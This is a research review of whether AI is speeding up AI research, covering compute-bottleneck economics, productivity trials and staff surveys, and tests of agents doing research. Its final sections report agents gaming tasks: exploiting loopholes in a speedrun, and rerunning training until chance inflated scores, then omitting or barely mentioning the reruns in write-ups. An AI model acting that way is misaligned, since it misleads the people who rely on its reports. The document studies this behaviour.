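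Which estimate is more accurate depends on whether small experiments can reveal what will work in large models. If they can, total research compute is the right measure, and a company with clever enough researchers can manage with fewer chips. If they can't, useful experiments need more compute with each new generation of models, and AI labour achieves little without more chips.

The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much that year on other research compute as on final training runs. The error matters only if the true ratio changed over time. In that case, the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments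 never changed. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, which would make compute and labour slight complements.

They consider the data behind the higher estimate somewhat better. But if that model were correct, accounting for the size of the leading AI models should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely.

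### The argument that chips are the bottleneck

Many people who doubt that AI can greatly speed up AI research argue that researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, that experiments need chips, and that past a certain point more thinking can't replace experiments. Epoch AI quantified this by noting that labour and capital in American manufacturing have an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.7. When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits how much research can speed up, even with unlimited AI labour.

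In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that ceiling assuming that labour and compute start out equally important. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with a labour elasticity of 0.35.

| σ | Maximum speed-up of algorithmic progress, labour elasticity 0.5 | Maximum speed-up, labour elasticity 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2× | 1.5× |
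| 0.67 | 4× | 2.4× |
| 0.71 | 6× | 2.9× |
| 0.83 | 32× | 9× |
| 0.87 | 102× | 18× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× | 74× |

With the manufacturing figure and the lower labour elasticity, the ceiling on the speed-up in algorithms is barely above the 2.8-fold needed to double the overall pace of AI progress. Without more chips, even a practically unlimited supply of AI researchers could then only just double that pace.

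Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide. Economists estimated its σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Their estimates also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was sixfold.

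Davidson also argues that experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many experimental models to a given level of capability. AI could also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and look for improvements that need little testing, such as better software tools around a finished model. Given these options, Davidson finds it implausible that the speed-up would be capped below a factor of 10. The research organisation Forethought interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*. They guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, which is consistent with both views.

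A sceptic can answer that reducing the computing power needed for small experiments doesn't help if only large ones are informative. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world had enough chips to run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck claim, but it isn't conclusive. As a reader pointed out, individual companies may have kept running as many large experiments as before, even if the world as a whole could run fewer.

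Another reader objected more broadly that compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while research labour has grown by three or four at most. If the two were strong complements, labour would now be so scarce relative to compute that extra chips would be nearly worthless, but companies keep buying them. Davidson accepted this as evidence against a low σ between labour and total compute. It is weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, whose number hasn't grown much.

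Davidson expects a σ between about 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of chips would limit progress only after AI labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. The exact value in that range makes little difference to the acceleration so far. With a labour elasticity of 0.35, a fourfold rise in effective labour speeds up algorithmic progress 1.62-fold if σ is 1, and 1.56-fold if it is 0.83. Even the manufacturing figure for σ gives about 1.5-fold. The dispute over σ matters for current acceleration only if σ is close to 0, as in Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate.

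Some models leave out labour. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the input that produces better algorithms, and sets aside the possibility that AI research sustains itself. In such a model, investment explains every acceleration because AI labour has no way to contribute. That can be a reasonable simplification for a forecast about chips, but it is not evidence that AI labour didn't matter.

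### How strong is the feedback loop?

So far, AI's help has been something added from outside. In reality, better algorithms produce more capable models, which increase research effort and so help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers to measure the strength of this loop:

- the return to research, λ/β;
- the proportional rise in research effort when models gain one ECI point;
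- the number of ECI points that models gain when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1, which means that efficiency grows about 2.7-fold.

AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three numbers is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 and the last number at 6.5, equivalent to 15 ECI points for a tenfold increase. The middle number then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. For example, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

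For comparison, they use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. Claude had gained 16 ECI points since February 2025, when there was almost no uplift, so the increase works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Since this is well below 15%, they conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

The 9% is probably too high for this purpose, because it measures people's productivity rather than total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that the effect on total research effort tends to be smaller. With a labour elasticity of 0.35, a fourfold uplift in productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

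But the threshold may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which is the older estimate and covers only pretraining. If efficiency grows sixfold a year while research effort still triples, the return to research is 1.6 and the threshold falls to 9.4%. With tenfold growth, the threshold falls to 7.3%, below the 9% inferred from staff reports. Their conclusion therefore holds only because much of the uplift is lost before it reaches the algorithms.

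An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If staff became twice as productive over the first 12 points, and twice as productive again over the last four, the gain per point would have been about 6% over the first 12 and 19% over the last four. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and don't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold.

They also suggest a way to estimate the same number without a survey. Older research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more inference compute. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes to AI inference gives the rise in research effort per point. If that share is 10%, the rise is 1.5% to 3%. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. OpenAI's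 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for coding inference could therefore matter a great deal, depending on how large that share became.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives a similar rule for research in any field. If machines get 1% better at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by 1% multiplied by those tasks' share of research spending. As the machines improve further, the gains shrink, because tasks only people can do become the bottleneck and take up more of the budget. The gains rise again if AI learns to do more tasks.

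Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that acceleration sustains itself only if AI quickly becomes able to do a larger share of research tasks and also quickly becomes able to do more work with the same chips. If only the share of tasks grows, a fixed supply of chips has to cover more and more work, and if only efficiency grows, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. Tadepalli combined trends in time horizons with estimates of algorithmic progress, and acceleration sustained itself in 49% of simulations. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from not knowing how fast efficiency improves. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it would make self-sustaining acceleration less likely.

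Forecasts show greater acceleration when they assume that AI already does all the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses historical estimates of the return to research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI. With full automation and no shortage of compute or data, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

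Those estimates may be too high, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They come from a period when compute was growing quickly, so they may include progress that came from added chips rather than staff. The average value of λ, 1.40, also suggests that they are too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, but Whitfill and Wu, like Tadepalli, assume that λ can't exceed 1 because some researchers duplicate each other's work. For two of the three areas, the 90% range for the return to research also includes values below 1, at which progress would fade.

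A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress. The figures of 3% and 9% per ECI point give a loop strength, S, of about 0.2 and 0.6 respectively. If S stays constant, Cunningham and colleagues' equations imply that algorithms eventually improve at least 1/(1−S) times as fast as they would without the loop, or 1.25 times for the lower strength and 2.5 times for the higher. But the loop multiplies the progress that comes from growth in staff and experiment compute, so it would add little if nobody paid for that growth.

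### When capabilities cause the investment

The economic models above treat the amounts of staff and chips as set from outside. But better AI models also bring in money that pays for their successors. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model by letting AI capabilities raise economic output, which finances more compute and data. Output can mean a country's GDP or a company's revenue. They consider it self-evident that the loop is already running at the company level.

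They leave measuring its strength to future work, but a crude estimate is possible. AI companies' revenue has typically tripled each year. If the best ECI score rises by 15.5 points a year, each point comes with about 7% more revenue. If companies increase their training compute in proportion, the same slope of 6.5 implies that the loop through revenue and training compute has a strength of about 0.46, similar to that of the research loop.

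This figure could be too high or too low. Revenue would have grown even without better models, as more customers learned to use the existing ones, so better capabilities don't account for all of the 7%. The calculation also leaves out money from investors, who could pay for chips now because they believe AI will soon do research. In that case, the expectation of AI labour would affect spending before that labour existed.

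In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, the strengths of the loops add up. A research loop of 0.5 and a funding loop of 0.6 would each die out alone, but together they would sustain an acceleration. The funding loop would operate even if people did all the work at an AI company, because revenue from a successful model would still pay for a larger successor, just as sales of a popular aeroplane pay for developing the next one.

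Investment is therefore partly an effect of better AI, so not every chip purchase is evidence against AI as the cause of faster progress. But not everything that Claude's revenue buys should be attributed to AI labour either. Giving a company's staff older AI tools while keeping its actual budget would isolate the effect of AI labour. Holding the budget to its earlier growth rate would not isolate the effect of investment, because it would also remove the money that better models earned.

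Rising prices weaken the funding loop. The company-level version of the model assumes that a company can buy more chips without raising their price. This assumption fits a single small buyer better than an industry whose largest companies compete for the same supply, as they did when rents for AI chips rose in early 2026. Data centre construction can also lag behind investment. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

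## Trials and surveys of people working with AI

How much AI can have sped up research depends on how much more productive it makes the people who use it. The most rigorous measurements are of programmers outside the leading AI companies. They suggest that this uplift was negligible or negative in early 2025 and has grown since, but that much of the gain in writing code does not carry over to finished software. Figures from inside the companies are higher, but they mostly come from asking staff.

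### Randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 experienced open-source developers. They did 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. Chance decided which tasks they could do with AI, so a consistent difference between the two sets of tasks should come from the AI. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

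The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to shorten the tasks by 24% and afterwards believed that it had shortened them by 20%. This result applies to the tools of February to June 2025 and to developers who knew their code so well that AI probably added little to their knowledge of it.

The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is of more lasting interest. They thought AI cut their time on tasks by 20%, which would mean they worked 1.25 times as fast. They actually took 19% longer, which means they worked at 0.84 times their speed without AI. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

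METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results alongside the earlier one:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, original developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
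| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial had become hard to run. Some developers would not take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others started tasks without AI and never finished them, or could not say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse to take part.

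A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose this developer does one such task and nine one-hour tasks, each of which AI shortens by 6%. A trial that includes only the nine short tasks would find a 6% saving. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 29 hours to about 10.5, which makes the developer 2.8 times as fast. But that figure is too high if the developer would never have spent 20 hours on the long task without AI.

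The tasks that developers did submit show no sign of such large gains. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was about 25% faster. These estimates do not cover the tasks that developers withheld.

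METR is considering other designs, such as short, better-paid trials or giving everyone the same tasks. It could also assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, which would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the rules. But even more of the keenest AI users would then refuse to take part.

### A company that doubled its output

Field studies avoid this problem by observing people at their normal jobs, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the shared code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January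 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their preferred estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. Output rose only about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with further use.

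The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target of this kind gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The developers seem to have written more code, but the study did not measure how much that code accomplished.

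The gain was about 44% in code collections created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This difference may help explain why the 2025 trial, which used mature projects, found a slowdown. It also suggests that AI companies could gain more than the average software company, since much of their code is new; Anthropic's, for example, dates from 2021 at the earliest.

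The company's spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The data did not let He and colleagues tell whether output rose because the models had improved or because developers were using them more. Output seemed to jump when new models came out, but it jumped just as much in August 2025, a month without a release that they had included as a check. Even a detailed field study may therefore be unable to separate the effect of better AI from the effect of more spending on it.

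It also does not show what happens when people use AI as heavily as the leading AI companies do. By August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using as much inference in two days as one of these developers paid for in a month.

Reviewers struggled to keep up as the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but that figure would not capture slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

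Anthropic says that Claude now reviews every proposed code change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Automation can therefore ease the bottleneck in review, but it does not fully replace human reviewers, since by this estimate it would have missed the other two thirds.

### From lines of code to finished software

In a larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed developers' work further towards the user. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI in the later year were probably using it privately.

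The study covers autocomplete tools that suggest code as a person types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. The middle column of the table gives the combined effect of all three on each stage of software production, and the last column gives the effect of only the agents that work alongside the developer.

| Stage | All AI tools | Agents working alongside the developer |
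|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× | 8.4× |
| Files changed | 3.9× | – |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× | – |
| Pull requests | 2.5× | 1.65× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× | – |
| Releases | 1.3× | 1.2× |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the study did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, because they cannot release software directly. The 30% therefore leaves out any releases those agents indirectly made possible.

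Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human effort that each later stage needs, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, so extra code helps little unless people also do more of that work.

The gains shrank further when the software reached users. The number of new apps grew in several large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

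The number of releases is an imperfect measure of output, since a developer who puts twice as many improvements into each release appears to have gained nothing. AI research also differs from selling apps, because a company can use an internal tool on the day someone writes it, without finding customers. But after the code is written, people still have to decide which results to believe and check that promising ideas work in large models. A large increase in code is therefore weak evidence of a large increase in research, even at a company that builds AI.

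### Anthropic's code

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The first figure is weak evidence of uplift, because AI could write most of a company's code without the company producing any more of it. The second is more useful, but Anthropic warns that it is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

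Thomas Kwa's note for METR gives Anthropic's figures by quarter and considers what might inflate them. One possible cause is that AI writes longer code to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, tasks done with AI involved an estimated 1.83 times as many added lines as tasks done without it, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa calls this estimate sketchy. The table extends Kwa's simplest model to each quarter. This model counts only help with coding and takes the square root of the increase in code.

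| Quarter | Code per person, relative to the years before coding agents | Implied uplift | Implied uplift if AI code is 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4× | 1.8× |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8× | 2.8× | 2.1× |

Kwa's own central estimate for mid-2026 is about 2.5-fold. Longer code probably can't explain most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, and output per person has more than tripled since. If AI also made everything except coding 1.3 times as productive, the 2.8-fold figure would rise to 3.2-fold.

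Anthropic's figures are hard to reconcile with the strong bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues found. In METR's note, Kwa considers an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between coding and the rest of a researcher's work. At that elasticity, AI would have to make coding about 114 times as fast for code output to rise 8-fold, and researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on coding. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that the elasticity at Anthropic must be at least 0.5.

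That conclusion assumes that people divide their time sensibly. Much of the extra code may be worth very little, in which case the amount of code could grow even if human work remained a severe bottleneck. Kwa reports that METR's staff now write a lot of barely useful code, such as a program that maps how a project's tasks depend on one another. Some of them may do it because coding with AI is fun.

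### What people say when asked

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked in three ways how much more value they produced with AI. One question asked how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another asked how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would need as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4-fold to 2-fold. When METR asked about speed instead, the median answer was threefold.

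Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times. In its first large survey, it found that employees used Claude in 60% of their work and reported a 50% productivity gain. The technical report on Claude Opus 4.6 included a smaller survey, with productivity estimates ranging from 1.3-fold to 8-fold. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked staff how much more they produced than they would have without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

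| Survey | Date | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5× |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 technical staff | 2× (median) |
| METR, value of work | February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 1.4× to 2× (medians) |
| METR, speed of work | February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 3× (median) |
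| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 130 staff on research teams | 4× (median) |

Reported uplift at Anthropic doubled between the last two polls, but part of the increase may be due to polling different groups of people. For the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic deliberately included people who maintain its systems, and got lower figures than in earlier surveys of its heaviest users. The Mythos Preview poll covered research teams.

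Small differences in how people understand a question can also change the results a lot. In the Opus 4.6 survey, 5 of the 16 respondents first said that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, either already or after three months of work on its tools. When Anthropic followed up, all five either had been using an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection, so the company reported the number as zero.

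METR reviewed the February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic relied on its model use survey. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of other evidence. Anthropic used the survey to argue that AI could not yet do its researchers' jobs, so the weaknesses of staff surveys don't always favour larger claims about AI.

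Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, questioned the fourfold figure before Anthropic had published the wording of the question. Taken literally, a fourfold uplift could mean that Anthropic would value AI as much as having its staff work without it but do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times their normal speed. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Claude was worth a speed-up of about 1.55-fold on this definition, or 1.75-fold for research engineering alone.

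The same person could honestly give very different answers under other definitions. Last week's tasks might have taken four times as long without AI, though the person would then have chosen different tasks. Or AI might be worth as much as hiring three more people for every current employee, which Redwood Research points out is much less valuable than making everyone four times as fast. The wording that Anthropic later published rules out some of these readings because the question is about projects that people would have pursued anyway. The company still expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than fourfold.

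Kwa's estimate of 2.5-fold is higher than Greenblatt's, but it is about three months newer, and Anthropic's code output rose considerably in that time. Both estimates are well below what staff reported. Anthropic estimated that the resulting speed-up of AI progress was less than twofold for Mythos Preview.

### Why self-reports tend to be too high

People who use AI choose different tasks. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If nothing else got faster, the researcher did 0.9 weeks of ordinary work plus 3 weeks' worth of web design, and so apparently worked 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters, the value of the week's work has barely changed or even fallen. This is probably one reason METR's respondents gave a higher figure for speed than for value, though METR had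 expected an even larger gap.

Estimates of time saved can also overstate the value of work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic, which reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge said a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid someone to do that, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

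Even questions about value don't fully solve the problem. Seven of METR's respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two value questions. METR could see the public results of two of these respondents and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may also have overcorrected or had work that suited AI less well.

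Heavy users of AI are also more likely to answer surveys. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. Those who used AI more reported larger gains. In METR's second trial, by contrast, the people who relied most on AI refused to work without it. The trial therefore probably understates the gains for typical programmers, while the surveys probably overstate them.

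### Has uplift grown?

If people always exaggerate uplift by the same factor, their answers still show how quickly it is growing. METR's respondents reported a 2-fold uplift in March 2026 and recalled a 1.3-fold uplift for March 2025, an increase of about 1.5-fold. The trials give a similar figure. Tasks took 19% longer with AI in the first trial, but took the original developers 18% less time with AI in the second, so their speed with AI relative to working by hand rose 1.45-fold (1.19 / 0.82). This agreement is encouraging, but the trial estimate is based on ten developers and the survey estimate relies on respondents' memory.

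The recalled figure of 1.3-fold is close to the speedup that developers in the 2025 trial believed they were getting, although AI was slowing them down. If people still overestimate by the factor of 1.5 found in that trial, the 2-fold uplift in METR's survey would be about 1.3-fold, and the 4-fold uplift at Anthropic about 2.7-fold. This correction is only illustrative, because the factor comes from 16 people in a very different job, but the corrected Anthropic figure is close to Kwa's estimate from code output.

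The exaggeration may also have grown, because as AI makes more tasks easier, people can take on more low-value work and count it as a gain. This complicates comparisons with later polls, including one at Anthropic in October 2026 that gave a figure of 12-fold. But AI tools have improved, and the trials, the field study and the surveys all suggest that uplift is rising. The growth in uplift matters more here than its level, because a constant uplift speeds up progress only for a while.

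The growth seems to have come too late to explain the start of Anthropic's acceleration. The company's capability index began to rise faster in October 2025, but its code output in that quarter implies that help with coding gave an uplift of at most about 1.6-fold. With a labour elasticity of 0.35 to 0.55, that would make overall AI progress only 10% to 16% faster, whereas the index sped up by roughly 90%. The same calculation gives 24% to 42% for the second quarter of 2026. Help with other research tasks and agents that run experiments on their own would add to these figures.

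## Tests of AI systems doing AI research on their own

AI can make researchers more productive without inventing anything, but the stronger versions of the self-improvement explanation depend on AI systems finding better algorithms themselves. The best agents now often beat skilled people at problems with a fixed goal and an automatic score, though agents have mostly failed when they also have to decide what is worth trying and whether they have really found something.

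### Fixed goals and automatic scores

Anthropic runs the same small test on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing set correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

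A 52-fold speedup on this test doesn't mean that Claude could speed up Anthropic's real training runs as much, because the test's starting code must have wasted most of its running time, whereas engineers at AI companies have spent years removing such waste from their own code. The human figure is also what a person achieves in a working day, not the best a person could do. But the test stayed the same, so Claude clearly went from slightly below a day's human work to far above it in eleven months.

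Anthropic also gave agents the problem of using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% by proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing the results. The agents ran for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power. Two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours, which would cost $12,000 at $150 an hour. By that estimate, the agents had about ten times as many hours and 1.5 times the budget.

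The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This is a serious limitation because a better algorithm contributes to AI progress only if it works in the models companies build. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

A later Anthropic study had similar strengths and limits, according to *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* in The Indian Express. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip and kept what worked. They improved a model's scores on all ten benchmarks of specific kinds of misbehaviour. Within six hours, on average, their best method beat what experienced researchers had proposed. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run. However, the method depends on the quality of the benchmarks, which people have to build and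 maintain.

### What the same money buys

Agents face a harder test when skilled people have already made the easy improvements. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy on eight chips as quickly as possible. METR (2026) classified the 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four recent records were credited jointly to a person and an AI agent. One of those agents found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but recent human records were not clearly deeper, so the ratings are weak evidence of a difference between agents and people.

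In July, METR (2026) ran agents on the contest and proposed a new measure, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people below that budget and worse value above it. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that a 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500.

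Six models then started from a record set in March 2026, each with 32 chips and up to $10,000 to cover experiments and the model's own running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when retested. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, whereas $10,000 of human labour would have produced a gain of about 4%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of these two models' ideas, but thought the ideas mostly adjusted settings and would do little for other models.

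The horizons depend heavily on what human work costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it probably underestimated the human cost, because it left out much of the background thinking and earlier research that contributors drew on. If the human cost were $10,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8 would have beaten people even with the full budget. The agents also spent 70% to 90% of their money on experiments, many of which were probably unnecessary.

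The pattern of diminishing gains is more reliable than the dollar figures. For the better models, each doubling of spending brought roughly the same improvement, so the last $5,000 bought about as much as the $2,500 before it. METR's *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, but a second agent of the same kind finds few left. An agent that outperforms people on a budget of $1,000 may therefore not outperform them on a budget of $10,000.

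The two models that failed, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both came out in August 2025, and Anthropic's capability index started rising faster that October. Unless Anthropic had much better models that it had not released, agents optimising code on their own can't have started that acceleration.

Newer models have gone further. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip. Claude Fable 5 improved on the best known solution, which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not do, but it also exploited loopholes in the task. By November, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

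### Finding a new method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

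Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar running times and excluded improvements due to luck, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have reached this result by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though they had identified in their reasoning that this would inflate the score. Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A company that used such agents would have to pay people to check everything the agents reported, which would reduce the saving.

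Besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble getting a published method to work. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score with a partial version of the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, got several bad results and gave up.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a broader task, producing a paper from a research question. They took the questions from two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when data no longer resembles a model's training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for the model's running costs and additional chip time. The original authors graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions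 and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The two agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

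Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that companies might use such reviews to train better research agents. But the researchers can't tell whether the AI reviewers can recognise a good paper, because the agents never produced one.

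Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. They also had their own preferred answers to the questions. In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways with different agent software, so a quirk of one model or tool is unlikely to explain the failures.

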